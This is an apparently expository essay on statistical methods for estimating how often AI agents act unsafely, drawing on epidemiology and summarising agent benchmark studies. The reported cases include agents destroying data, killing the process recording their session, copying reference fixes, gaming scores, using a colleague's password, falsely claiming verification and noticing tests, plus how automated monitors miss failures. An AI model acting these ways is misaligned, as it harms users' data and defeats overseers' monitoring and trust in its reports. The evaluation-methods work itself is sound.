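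Cronin and Vickers (2008) give the example of an invented cancer screening programme in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Surgeons biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with a normal scan and find cancer in 5. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

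*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains the standard correction, which comes from Begg and Greenes, who described the problem in 1983. It uses the biopsied patients to fill in the expected results for the rest. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among all 100. One in eight of those with normal scans had it, which implies 50 among all 400. The scan therefore detected an estimated 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%. The correction also raises the estimated specificity from 58% to 91%. For one test with two possible results, this is equivalent to weighting each biopsied patient by the inverse of their inclusion probability.

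The correction assumes that only the test result affected who was examined. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that the correction becomes unreliable when doctors also use other information about the patient. Reviewers of agent logs could easily cause this problem by choosing the unflagged runs that look most suspicious. In the invented corpus, the keyword search returned about 150 runs that the judge had not flagged, and 10 of them were unsafe. If reviewers took their 100 unflagged runs from this list, they would find six or seven unsafe ones. Weighting each by 93.5 would raise the estimated rate to about 7.7%.

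The keyword list is still useful if the researcher treats the runs it picks out as a third group with its own inclusion probability. People could read all 150 and give each a weight of 1, then sample the remaining unflagged runs at random. The Begg and Greenes method extends similarly to several screening tests, with a separate estimate for each combination of results.

### One missed case

No real sample contains 0.43 of a case. Suppose people find 25 unsafe runs among the 100 flagged ones. The estimate then depends heavily on how many they find among the 100 unflagged ones:

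| Unsafe runs found among 100 unflagged | Chance of this result | Estimated rate | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 1.6% | 100% |
| 1 | 28% | 2.6% | 63% |
| 2 | 6% | 3.5% | 46% |

Each unsafe run adds 0.94 points to the estimated rate. The estimator is unbiased, so its estimates average 2% over many samples, but about two in three are too low. No row comes close to the true sensitivity of 80%.

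The first row is the most misleading. Its margin is only 0.5 points around 1.6%, because the variance formula assigns no uncertainty to a group with no observed cases. But even if a random sample of 100 unflagged runs contains no unsafe ones, as many as 3% of all unflagged runs, or about 276, could be unsafe. The rate for the whole log could then be as high as 4.4%.

A safe run that a reviewer wrongly labels unsafe counts as much toward the estimated rate as a real case. If reviewers made this mistake on one in every 100 safe runs, the unflagged group alone would add nearly a percentage point to the rate. Having a second person check every apparent case in that group is therefore worthwhile.

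Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in published medical research. A study of self-collected swabs for detecting cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The study found no false negatives among the 122 women who had the definitive examination, and a single false negative would have reduced the corrected sensitivity to 70%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive examination. The 95% confidence intervals for the corrected AUROC contained the true value only 77% of the time.

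The correction can work well when a study has found enough missed cases. In a heart-disease study with 32 false negatives, the corrected sensitivity was 65%, and with 25 or 40 false negatives it would have changed only to 68% or 62%. Finding 32 missed cases in the invented corpus would require reading about 7,500 unflagged runs. A few hundred reviews can give a researcher a rough failure rate, but probably not a useful estimate of the judge's sensitivity.

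### Dividing the reviews

How precise the rate is also depends on how the researcher divides the reviews between flagged and unflagged runs. These are the 95% margins for 200 reviews in the invented corpus:

| Flagged runs read | Unflagged runs read | Margin around 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 187 | ±1.7 points |
| 63 | 137 | ±1.2 points |
| 100 | 100 | ±1.3 points |
| 150 | 50 | ±1.7 points |
| 200 | 0 | No estimate of missed cases |

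The first row divides the reviews in proportion to group size. The second uses the best division, called Neyman allocation, which makes the number of reviews in each group proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)). A group therefore gets more reviews if it is larger or if its runs are more evenly split between cases and non-cases.

Using that rule exactly requires knowing p for each group, which the reviews are meant to estimate. In this example a rough guess is enough, because any division that includes 40 to 100 flagged runs gives a margin of 1.2 or 1.3 points. A researcher could read a few dozen runs from each group first and then decide how to divide the rest.

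Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider Neyman allocation generally impractical for this reason. They instead divide the labels among groups in proportion to size, and within each group they are more likely to pick items that a score marks as probable errors. They tested this method on ordinary classifiers, not on agents. For a model that misread about 1% of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way gave about a ninth of the mean squared error of a random sample.

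The gain was smaller on other datasets and depended on the quality of the score. On breast cancer data, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but sampling by score with groups did better. On a second set of digits, adding groups made sampling by score less efficient.

A judge that scores each run could be used in the same way, but very small inclusion probabilities can let a single run distort the estimate. If a run had a 0.1% chance of being read and turned out to be unsafe, it would count as 1,000 runs and add 10 percentage points to the estimated rate in the invented corpus. Setting a minimum probability for every run avoids this.

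### Four scanners tested on five benchmarks

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used a two-phase design on real agent runs. They were looking for faults in the benchmarks, not unsafe actions, and wrote four scanners, which are prompts that tell a language model what to look for in a trajectory:

- ground truth access, where the agent can see the answer or other information it should not have
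- answer format ambiguity, where the task doesn't make clear what form the answer should take
- guessing vulnerability, where an agent could pass by guessing
- tool failure, where broken software or a missing resource gets in the agent's way

Each scanner ran with GPT-5.4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test runs came from five benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, CORE-Bench (reproducing the results of published research), KernelBench (writing code for graphics processors), Tau2 (customer service) and CVE-Bench. The scanners and the human reviewers scored runs from 0 to 3, and a score of 2 or more counted as a violation.

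For each benchmark, the team aimed to have people review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged runs, and weighted the results by the inverse of each run's inclusion probability. People completed 742 reviews in all. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Scanner | Model | Violations flagged among those reviewed | Weighted sensitivity | Weighted specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth access | GPT-5.4 | 52 of 62 (84%) | 70% (58–84) | 84% (82–86) |
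| Ground truth access | Sonnet 4.6 | 32 of 62 (52%) | 42% (33–53) | 95% (93–97) |
| Answer format ambiguity | GPT-5.4 | 14 of 20 (70%) | 25% (13–51) | 97% (96–98) |
| Answer format ambiguity | Sonnet 4.6 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 45% (27–70) | 89% (87–91) |
| Guessing vulnerability | GPT-5.4 | 18 of 19 (95%) | 93% (80–100) | 86% (80–92) |
| Guessing vulnerability | Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 19 (47%) | 44% (29–64) | 94% (89–98) |
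| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 74% (42–100) | 89% (88–90) |
| Tool failure | Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 17% (0–46) | 92% (91–93) |

Weighting lowers the sensitivity in every row. The largest drop is for GPT-5.4 on answer formats, from 70% to 25%. It missed only six of the violations that people found, but those six must represent at least about 40 runs in the full set.

The intervals for sensitivity are wide because violations were rare. Mohl and colleagues had hoped to confirm about 100 for each scanner but confirmed at most 62. The results are still good enough to rule out some uses. With Sonnet 4.6, the tool-failure scanner flagged 17% of runs with a real violation and 8% of the others, so a flag is very weak evidence of a violation. The scanner did better with GPT-5.4, but people would still have rejected about five in six of its flags.

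Accepting a flag from either model caught 61% of the format ambiguities, more than either model caught alone, but lowered specificity to 87%. This trade is reasonable in a two-phase design because people remove the false alarms, and missed cases cause most of the uncertainty.

Many of the false alarms came from particular benchmarks. Both models flagged nearly all CVE-Bench runs as potential ground truth access, apparently because the benchmark's tasks involve looking for information that agents are not supposed to have. On CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 often reported missing software packages as tool failures, although installing them is part of the task. On Tau2, it treated ordinary messages between the simulated customer and the agent as leaked answers. It gave one run the highest severity score because a message contained an order number, but the human reviewer scored that run zero.

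These are real examples of the spectrum bias described earlier. Sampling each benchmark separately deals with it in principle, but 25 unflagged runs are too few to measure a low rate of missed violations.

Some of the flags were valuable. People confirmed that agents on CORE-Bench could often read the answer from the code for a plot without running the analysis, and that an agent on SWE-bench Verified had found the official fix in the project's later history and copied it.

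### Reviewers who can see the flags

Mohl and colleagues let their reviewers see the scanners' output for the test runs. This probably helped the reviewers notice violations buried in long trajectories, but it also made the human labels less independent of the scanners they were meant to check. A reviewer who reads a confident explanation of a violation may accept it too easily, and one who sees that a scanner found nothing may read less carefully.

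Both effects would make the scanners look more accurate. Suppose reviewers of the invented corpus overlooked half of the unsafe runs that the judge had not flagged. On average, the estimated rate would fall from 2% to 1.8%, and the judge's apparent sensitivity would rise from 80% to 89%. If they also marked a tenth of the judge's 490 false alarms as unsafe, the estimated rate would be about 2.3%. The two mistakes would partly cancel out in the rate, but together they would inflate the judge's apparent accuracy further.

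The reviewers did not see scanner output when they labelled the runs used to develop the scanners. Sensitivity was higher on the test runs for some scanners and lower for others, so there is no clear sign of inflated agreement. But the two sets came from partly different benchmarks, and the team had tuned the scanners on the development runs, so the comparison is weak evidence either way. Reviewers could test this better by recording one label before seeing the scanner's output and another afterwards. The first labels would give an independent measure of accuracy, and the second would show how much the scanner helped.

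### When a review finds nothing

Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many runs someone must read, without finding a violation, to rule out a violation rate of 5% or more. They assume that people check every apparent violation, so there are no false alarms. If the true rate is p and the reader's sensitivity is s, each random run has a probability p × s of producing a finding. The probability of finding nothing in n independent runs is

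(1 − p × s)ⁿ

To rule out the rate with 95% confidence, this has to be no more than 5%, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p × s)

For small rates, this is about 3 ÷ (p × s). Mohl and colleagues assume a sensitivity of 80% for people and 50% for scanners. With p at 5%, the exact formula gives 74 runs for people and 119 for scanners, which they round to 75 and 120. The table extends the calculation to lower rates, including the invented corpus's rates of 2% for unsafe actions and 0.4% for severe ones.

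| Rate to rule out | Sensitivity 100% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 149 | 239 |
| 2% | 149 | 186 | 299 |
| 0.4% | 748 | 935 | 1,497 |

An appendix to their paper gives 99 runs at 100% sensitivity and 199 runs at 50% sensitivity for a rate of 2.5%. Those figures are for a rate of 3%, and the correct figures for 2.5% are 119 and 239.

The assumed scanner sensitivity of 50% is meant to be conservative, but five of the eight scanner-model combinations tested fell below it. At 25% sensitivity, finding nothing in 120 runs rules out only rates above about 10%. The formula also treats runs as independent, but repeated attempts at the same task usually provide less information than independent runs would.

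### Checking only the flagged runs

In many audits, people check only what a detector flagged. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Fourteen models attempted each task eight times, giving 2,912 runs. Language models searched every run for attempts to raise the score without doing the intended work, and people checked each finding that entered the count.

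They counted 38 attempts, or 1.3% of runs. This figure has a proper denominator and should contain few false alarms, but it depends on which unclear cases are counted. Adding 11 borderline cases they left out would raise it to 1.7%. Excluding ten runs that reused published example shapes, which they call the least clear-cut kind, would lower it to 1.0%.

The number of attempts that the language models missed is a larger uncertainty. The true rate would be 1.6% if they caught 80% of attempts, but 5.2% if they caught only a quarter, as GPT-5.4 did with ambiguous answer formats. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that finding no attempts by a model does not prove there were none. The reviewers found none in 208 runs of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example. Assuming the runs were independent, this would rule out a rate above 1.4% if the reviewers caught every attempt, or above 2.9% if they caught half.

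Reading a random sample of the other 2,874 runs would help, but it would take a lot of work. The leading model used an average of 211 million tokens per attempt, and even in a sample of 100 runs, each newly found attempt would add about a percentage point to the rate. For a log like this, it may be more practical to scan every run with a second, different detector and have people check a sample of the runs that only one of the two flagged. That would reveal some of the missed attempts, but not those that both detectors missed.

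Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, are more explicit about what their labels can't support. They gave coding agents repair tasks and then created obstacles, such as a source folder the agent had no permission to change. They collected 19,371 runs from eight models and used fixed rules to search every run for five kinds of unsafe request, including guessing passwords and reading protected credentials.

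Among runs where an obstacle needed outside help and the agent had seen enough to know it, 3.9% went on to make an unsafe request. Giving agents a tool for asking a person for help reduced this to 0.7%. Both figures leave out unsafe requests that the rules did not cover. The comparison between them is more reliable than either figure alone, provided the rules missed about the same share in both conditions. However, runs with the tool also ended sooner, so agents had less time to do harm.

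Chen and colleagues also wanted to know how often agents falsely claimed to have verified their repairs. Of 5,674 verification claims, their audit found that the record supported 37 and contradicted 17, and it left the other 5,620 unresolved. The share of contradicted claims could therefore be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.35%. The researchers conclude that auditing 0.95% of the claims does not support a rate for all of them.

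The main obstacle is that the resolved claims may not be representative, rather than that there are few of them. A claim counted as resolved only if the audit found evidence that settled it, and claims that were easy to settle may have been true more often, or less often, than the rest. If the 54 resolved claims had been a random sample, the 17 contradictions would put the share of contradicted claims at about 31%, with a 95% interval from roughly 19% to 44%.

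## Why mined failures look more serious than failures in general

Serious failures are often the easiest to find. An agent that wipes a database usually leaves a recognisable command in the log, while one that opens a file it had no reason to read may leave nothing unusual. If a search finds severe failures more easily than minor ones, the failures it collects will be more serious on average than failures in general, even if every one is genuine. Epidemiologists face the same problem whenever a new disease appears, and call it preferential ascertainment of severe cases.

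### Fatality figures early in an epidemic

The case-fatality risk is the share of people with a disease who die of it. The simplest estimate divides reported deaths by reported cases. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* describes two errors in this estimate. Mild cases often go unrecorded, which makes the disease look deadlier than it is. But the estimate can also be too low, because some recorded patients die after it is made.

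Both errors affected early figures for the 2009 influenza pandemic. By early May, Mexico had 1,204 confirmed cases and 48 deaths among people with confirmed infections, a ratio of 4%. Lipsitch, Lajous and colleagues (2009), in *Use of Cumulative Incidence of Novel Influenza A/H1N1 in Foreign Travelers*, used infections among foreign visitors to estimate how many cases Mexico had missed, because the visitors' home countries were more likely to detect mild infections. They concluded that at least 113,000 to 375,000 Mexicans had caught the virus in April. Dividing the 48 deaths by those totals gives 0.01% to 0.04%. But they warn that this figure would mislead too, because some infected people had yet to die and many patients with severe pneumonia had never been tested.

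The fatality figure also depends on how ill people must be to be counted. In Mexico's social security health system, 2% of patients with confirmed infections died, compared with 14% of those in hospital, according to *Impact of antiviral treatment and hospital admission delay on risk of death*.

The delay between recording cases and recording deaths had a large effect during the 2003 SARS outbreak. By 12 May, the World Health Organization had reported 552 deaths among 7,447 cases, or 7.4%. Galvani, Lei and Jewell (2003), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, left out people who were still ill and divided deaths by deaths plus recoveries, which gave 14.7%. Thomas and Marks (2021), in *Estimating the case fatality ratio for COVID-19 using a time-shifted distribution analysis*, report that the ratio of deaths to cases in Hong Kong rose from 5.3% on 17 April to 17.0% by the end of the outbreak.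 The error is larger when an epidemic grows faster. If deaths enter the records three weeks after cases and the number of cases doubles every two weeks, the estimate will be too low by a factor of about 2.8 (2 to the power of 3/2).

### Severe and minor failures in the invented corpus

The keyword search in the invented corpus found 50 of the 200 unsafe runs. Suppose it was much better at finding severe ones:

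| | In the log | Found by the search | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Minor | 160 | 24 | 15% |
| All unsafe runs | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Unsafe share of all 10,000 runs | 2% | 0.5% | |
| Severe share of unsafe runs | 20% | 52% | |

Unsafe actions are four times as common as they appear in these results, and most are minor. A researcher who took the results at face value would conclude that unsafe actions are rare but usually severe.

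The error in the severe share depends only on how much more likely the search is to find a severe run than a minor one. Here that ratio is 65 ÷ 15, or 4.33. The odds that an unsafe run is severe are 40 ÷ 160, or 0.25, so the odds among the runs the search finds are 0.25 × 4.33 = 1.08, a share of 52%. A search that found one and a half times as many of each kind would give the same 52%, so finding more failures does not by itself make the severity figures more accurate.

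The count of severe cases still gives a lower bound on how common they are. If people confirm that each of the 26 happened and was severe, then at least 0.26% of runs contained a severe unsafe action, compared with the true 0.4%. The 52% is an upper bound on the severe share if the search was at least as good at finding severe cases as minor ones.

A researcher who knows the share found at each level of severity can correct both errors by dividing each count by that share:

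26 ÷ 0.65 + 24 ÷ 0.15 = 40 + 160 = 200

Those shares are hard to estimate. The search returned 200 runs, 150 of them harmless, and left out 9,800 runs that contain 14 severe cases and 136 minor ones. A random sample of 500 of these would include about seven minor cases and, nearly half the time, no severe ones. But even a rough correction helps. If the researcher assumed the search had found 10% of minor cases, the estimated share of failures that are severe would be 14%, and if they assumed 20%, it would be 25%. Both are much closer to the true 20% than the uncorrected 52%.

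Presanis, De Angelis and colleagues (2009) made this kind of correction in *The Severity of Pandemic H1N1 Influenza in the United States*, using data from New York and Milwaukee. They assumed that health departments had confirmed roughly 20% to 35% of the cases that doctors saw, but about 90% of deaths. They estimated that 0.048% of people with symptoms died, compared with 0.081% if they assumed that detection was equally good at every level. When they instead used a telephone survey to estimate how many New Yorkers had been ill, the estimate was 0.007%. The method of estimating mild cases therefore changed the result more than the correction for detection did.

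A change in how cases are found can also look like a change in how severe they are. Until 20 May 2009, about 3% of people with confirmed infections in Milwaukee were in hospital, and then the share rose to between 6% and 8%. Presanis and colleagues judged that the city had begun testing fewer mild cases, and they left the later data out of that part of their analysis. In the invented corpus, the researcher might remove some vague keywords and then find 12 minor cases instead of 24. The number of unsafe runs found would fall from 50 to 38, and the severe share would rise from 52% to 68%. The agent would seem to fail less often but more seriously, although its behaviour had not changed.

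### Serious harm in runs that passed

Some searches make failures look less serious than they are. Irreversible harm may cause no error message, so it can easily occur in a run that passes. Suppose 24 of the corpus's 40 severe runs passed. Someone who read only the 4,000 failed runs would find 120 unsafe ones, of which only 16 (13%) were severe.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains coding tasks in which an agent can succeed and still cause harm. In one, the user asked for a script that adds the contents of one file to another and still works if run twice. The agent avoided adding the text twice by emptying the source file, which the user hadn't requested. Leading agents completed 95% of the benchmark's 150 tasks on average, but only 37% without the harm each task tested for. These percentages are weak evidence of how common such harm is, because the researchers reworked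 each task until an agent both passed it and caused the harm.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found that on more ordinary customer-service tasks, GPT-5 violated procedure in about 27% of its successes, though many of these violations may have been minor. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, found 331 trajectories that a judge marked as violations but an automatic check had missed. In 46 of them, the agent obtained the secret answer by a forbidden route but never submitted it, so the check had nothing to detect.

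Inspecting the computer after a run can also miss harm. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), a judge that did this could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. In a keylogging case, the harm had not yet taken effect when the judge inspected the computer. Repairs can also fail later. On *InfraBench*, agents passed 91.5% of checks on whether a system worked but 80.9% of checks on whether the repair would last, for example through a restart. The two sets of checks cover somewhat different tasks, so the gap only roughly indicates how many repairs would fail later.

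### A safety audit of 2,518 trajectories

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, looked for unsafe actions in both passed and failed runs. Their collection has 1,851 runs from terminal tasks, 565 from software engineering and 102 from biological data analysis. They generated the biology runs and took the rest from existing datasets.

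A keyword scan found possible unsafe actions. A language-model judge then assessed each one using the full trajectory and recorded its type and severity, whether the task required it, whether it was reversible, and whether the agent acknowledged the risk. The main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged 65 actions. It rated all of them unnecessary and 75% irreversible, and found that the agent acknowledged no risk in 97%. In one run, the agent deleted the software packages installed in its environment. In another, it killed the process that was recording its session, and the grader still marked the task as solved.

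The 65 actions came from at most 2.6% of the runs, since one run can contain several. That limit depends on the judge. Rahman and colleagues also used Gemini 3.5 Flash as a judge, and the two judges' verdicts differed most on safety. Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action. The study's other totals imply about 1,150 solved runs, so the rate among them is between 0.3% and 1.2%. Neither the 2.6% limit nor this range includes unsafe actions that the search missed.

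### How a text search could find the actions and also miss them

Rahman and colleagues also report that a scan using regular expressions would miss 77% of the 65 actions. A regular expression is a pattern for matching text, such as any command that starts with "rm" and ends with a folder name. This is puzzling because a keyword scan is also a text search, and it must have found all 65 if the judge considered only the actions it proposed.

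The keyword scan may have been much broader than the regular expressions. It could have picked out every mention of deleting or overwriting and left the judge to reject the false alarms, while the regular expressions matched only a few well-known dangerous commands. In that case, the 77% would show that a narrow list misses most of what a broad list finds, not that text searches in general miss most unsafe actions, and a different pair of lists would give a different percentage.

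The judge may also have found other unsafe actions while reading, which would fit the researchers' conclusion that only reading the whole trajectory catches most of them. But if the judge read only trajectories the scan had flagged, it could not have counted unsafe actions in the others.

Under both explanations, the 77% miss rate is based only on the 65 actions that the audit found, of which the regular expressions would have caught about 15. If the audit missed another 65 actions that the regular expressions would also miss, their true miss rate would be 88%. Comparing the two scans by capture–recapture would not reveal the missing actions, because the scans are unlikely to be independent.

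### How the search may have shaped the results

The search method probably also affected which kinds of actions appear among the 65. They include 19 file overwrites, 17 data deletions, 13 destroyed databases, 6 killed processes and 6 cases of interference with system controls. Most of these involve commands that a keyword list would probably include. An agent that sent private data to the wrong person might use the same command as one that sent an ordinary message, so a keyword scan could easily miss the mistake.

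Destructive commands are also especially likely to be irreversible. About 49 of the 65 actions (75%) were irreversible and 16 were reversible. If the search was three times as likely to find an irreversible action as a reversible one, only about half of all unsafe actions were irreversible (49 ÷ (49 + 3 × 16)), and 75% would be much too high an estimate.

The other two percentages may partly reflect what the judge counted as unsafe. A judge is unlikely to flag a deletion that the task required, which could explain why all 65 actions were unnecessary. An agent that recognises a risk may also make a backup first, and its action may then no longer count as unsafe. Some trajectories, from a scaffold called OpenHands, don't include the agent's reasoning, so an agent could have considered the risk without leaving a record.

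Rahman and colleagues found that these characteristics were similar with both judges, which makes them less likely to result from one judge's biases. The search could still be biased, since a second judge given the same candidates would describe the same kinds of actions. The audit is good evidence that agents sometimes destroy data unnecessarily, including in runs that pass, but much weaker evidence that three-quarters of unsafe actions are irreversible.

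### Mistake labels and the TRAVERSE benchmark

Rahman and colleagues also had labels for whether each step in the coding and terminal runs was correct, but these are a poor guide to safety. A step was labelled a mistake only if it led the agent away from solving the task, which deleting somebody's files may not do. Of the 65 unsafe actions, 54% were on steps labelled correct, so a search limited to the labelled mistakes would have missed them.

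TRAVERSE, a benchmark built from the labels, tests whether a judge can find the first mistake in a trajectory. Its 1,423 trajectories exclude those with missing or malformed steps, and the mix of correct and failed runs was adjusted. The set is therefore suitable for comparing judges, but not for estimating how often agents make mistakes. About 62% of its trajectories contain a mistake, compared with 45% of the original collection. For terminal tasks alone, the share rose from 45% to 75%.

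Removing damaged records, like dropping crashed runs, could remove some of the most serious failures, such as runs in which an agent kills the process recording its session.

Readers can't correct for this selection because the reported totals are too inconsistent to show how likely each kind of run was to enter the benchmark. TRAVERSE has 600 software engineering trajectories, but the collection it came from reportedly has only 565. The study also gives the size of the whole collection as 2,620 in one place and 2,518 in others. The difference is 102, the number of biology runs, so the researchers may have counted those runs twice.

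### What severity means in a sandbox

Most benchmark runs take place in a sandbox, an isolated environment that researchers can delete and rebuild. Rahman and colleagues describe a benchmark run in which an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment. In the task's scenario, this destroyed weeks of computation, but it is unlikely that anyone lost real work.

A severity rating can therefore refer to the act, its consequence in the sandbox, or its likely consequence elsewhere. These need different evidence and can give very different answers:

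| Subject of the rating | Evidence needed | Example: an agent deletes a customer database in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| The act | What the agent knew and had permission to do | Reckless, if it did not check for a backup |
| The consequence | The environment before and after the run | Total loss inside the sandbox and none outside |
| The likely consequence elsewhere | The backups, permissions and users in a particular real setting | Anything from a short interruption to permanent loss |

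In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) have a judge give one score from 1 to 10 for how far the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and another for the impact of those actions. In one scenario, the agent can't submit its code because the system rejects its password, but a colleague's password is in a nearby file. Using it would be a clear breach of trust even if the code were harmless. The first score has a firmer basis than the second, because the agent's choices are real but the consequences are fictional, with a language model playing the user and writing the results of the agent's commands.

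*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades actions from 0 to 6 according to whether the environment can undo them, whether they affect other people, and whether they give someone new access. Deleting a user's file scores 3 because the simulated cloud drive cannot restore it, but would score 2 on a drive that keeps old versions. Three language-model judges mostly agreed with a rule-based version of the scale, but on average they rated actions slightly too severely. They also gave only a 4 to every case in the top category, where an agent takes increasingly harmful steps. A language model's grades could therefore distort the share of failures rated severe even if the search had found every failure.

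A benchmark can also check an agent's action and its consequences separately. On *InfraBench*, a language model flagged 27 of 16,511 commands as potentially dangerous, while automatic tests checked whether data and connections had survived. A flag is a reason to look more closely, and a failed test shows that something broke. According to *InfraBench*, neither measures the full severity of an incident in a working system.

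Recreating real incidents gives better evidence about likely consequences, because the original damage is known. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) ran two commercial coding agents through reconstructions of ten destructive incidents. Both agents repeated one incident, a deletion involving placeholder files, in every session. Neither caused harm in the other nine, but each agent had only three sessions per incident, and three safe sessions can't rule out a harm rate as high as 63% for that incident (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

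An agent's beliefs about its environment also make the act harder to judge. Deleting files in a disposable sandbox may be reasonable if the agent knows the sandbox is disposable, so a careless act there may not predict carelessness elsewhere. But an agent that suspects a test may be more careful than usual. Lim and Neo found a few runs in which an agent wondered whether it was being tested, including one where Kimi K3 speculated that a locked file might be part of a test. Such a suspicion appears in a trajectory only if the agent writes it down.

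The 40 severe runs in the invented corpus include those in which the agent destroyed data that nobody could restore. If a company's backups could have undone the damage in 30 of the 40, only 10 would be severe at that company, and the severe rate would fall from 0.4% to 0.1% even though the agent behaved the same way. Researchers can let readers make this adjustment by publishing, with each severity rating, what the agent did, what it had permission to do and what the environment could restore.

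## How repeated attempts at the same tasks affect certainty

The usual formula for a failure rate's margin of error treats every run as separate evidence. For a 2% rate in 10,000 runs, it gives a margin of 0.27 percentage points at 95% confidence. But the 10,000 runs in the invented corpus come from a single agent attempting 500 tasks 20 times each. If a task's confusing instructions lead the agent to delete a database on one attempt, it may well do the same on many of the other 19.

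### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, r, measures how alike attempts at the same task are. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks:

r = variance between tasks ÷ (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

The correlation between attempts at the same task, r, ranges from 0, when every task has the same failure rate, to 1, when all attempts at a task end the same way. Suppose r is 0.3 for unsafe actions in the corpus, where 2% of runs are unsafe. If one attempt at a task is unsafe, any other attempt at it has a 31% chance of being unsafe (0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98).

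The design effect is the factor by which this similarity increases the variance of an estimated rate. For m attempts per task,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

With 20 attempts and an r of 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so the 10,000 runs carry as much information as about 1,500 independent ones. The margin grows by the square root of 6.7, from 0.27 to 0.71 points. Other ways of spreading the same 200 unsafe runs give very different margins:

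| Spread of the unsafe runs | r | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | Margin around 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance on every task | 0 | 1 | 10,000 | ±0.27 points |
| 6% on 100 hard tasks, 1% on 400 easy ones | 0.02 | 1.4 | 7,200 | ±0.32 points |
| Intermediate | 0.3 | 6.7 | 1,500 | ±0.71 points |
| Every attempt at 10 tasks, none elsewhere | 1 | 20 | 500 | ±1.23 points |

For a rare event, r becomes large only when a few tasks produce most of the cases, so a sixfold difference between hard and easy tasks hardly matters here.

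In education research, r is typically between 0.01 and 0.10 for people taught at the same site, according to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*. Attempts by the same agent at the same task can be much more alike. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found r between 0.30 and 0.77 when two models attempted each question in GAIA, a test of general assistants, 64 times. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in agents' stored notes, found a lower r of 0.077 across 360 runs on 36 facts.

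The GAIA figures are for correct answers, and r may differ for unsafe actions. The closest match to the rarity of unsafe actions is GPT-4o's success on GAIA's hardest questions, which it answered correctly 6.6% of the time, with an r of 0.30.

### More tasks or more attempts

Extra attempts at the same tasks soon do little to reduce the margin. With an r of 0.3, five attempts at each of the 500 tasks would give a margin of 0.81 points. Twenty attempts at each, or 10,000 runs, would give 0.71, and no number of attempts at these tasks could bring it below 0.67. The same 10,000 runs spread over 2,000 tasks, with five attempts at each, would give 0.41.

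Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a formula that separates the two kinds of variation. However, the formula they recommend for confidence intervals treats all runs as independent, and would give 0.27 points for the corpus for any r.

These margins assume that the 500 tasks are a sample from a larger set of similar tasks. If a developer cares only about these 500, differences between tasks add no uncertainty, and the margin for the agent's underlying rate is 0.23 points. Someone who has read every run and wants only to describe the log needs no margin.

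Repeating a whole benchmark shows only how much results vary when an agent attempts the same tasks again. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs by repeating 500 software tasks ten times in each of 12 set-ups. In one set-up, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points between repeats. If each repeat had used a new random set of 500 tasks, the standard deviation would have been about 2.2 points.

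### Cases in only a few tasks

The design effect corrects the width of a normal interval but leaves it symmetric around the estimate. Suppose the corpus's 40 severe runs are all the attempts at just two tasks. With a design effect of 20, the normal formula gives 0.4% plus or minus 0.55 percentage points, an interval that starts below zero and ends at 0.95%. An exact calculation based on two affected tasks in 500 gives 0.05% to 1.4%, so the true rate could be more than three times the estimate.

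A common alternative is to resample by task, also called a cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 500 tasks at random from the original 500, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all 20 runs of each task drawn, counting them twice if the task comes up twice.
3. Calculate the failure rate.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The bootstrap resamples whole tasks, keeping all the attempts at a task together, so its range reflects how similar those attempts are without requiring an estimate of r. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* treats the design effect as a rule of thumb and relies on the bootstrap when the two might disagree. Resampling individual runs would separate attempts at the same task and bring back the 0.27-point margin.

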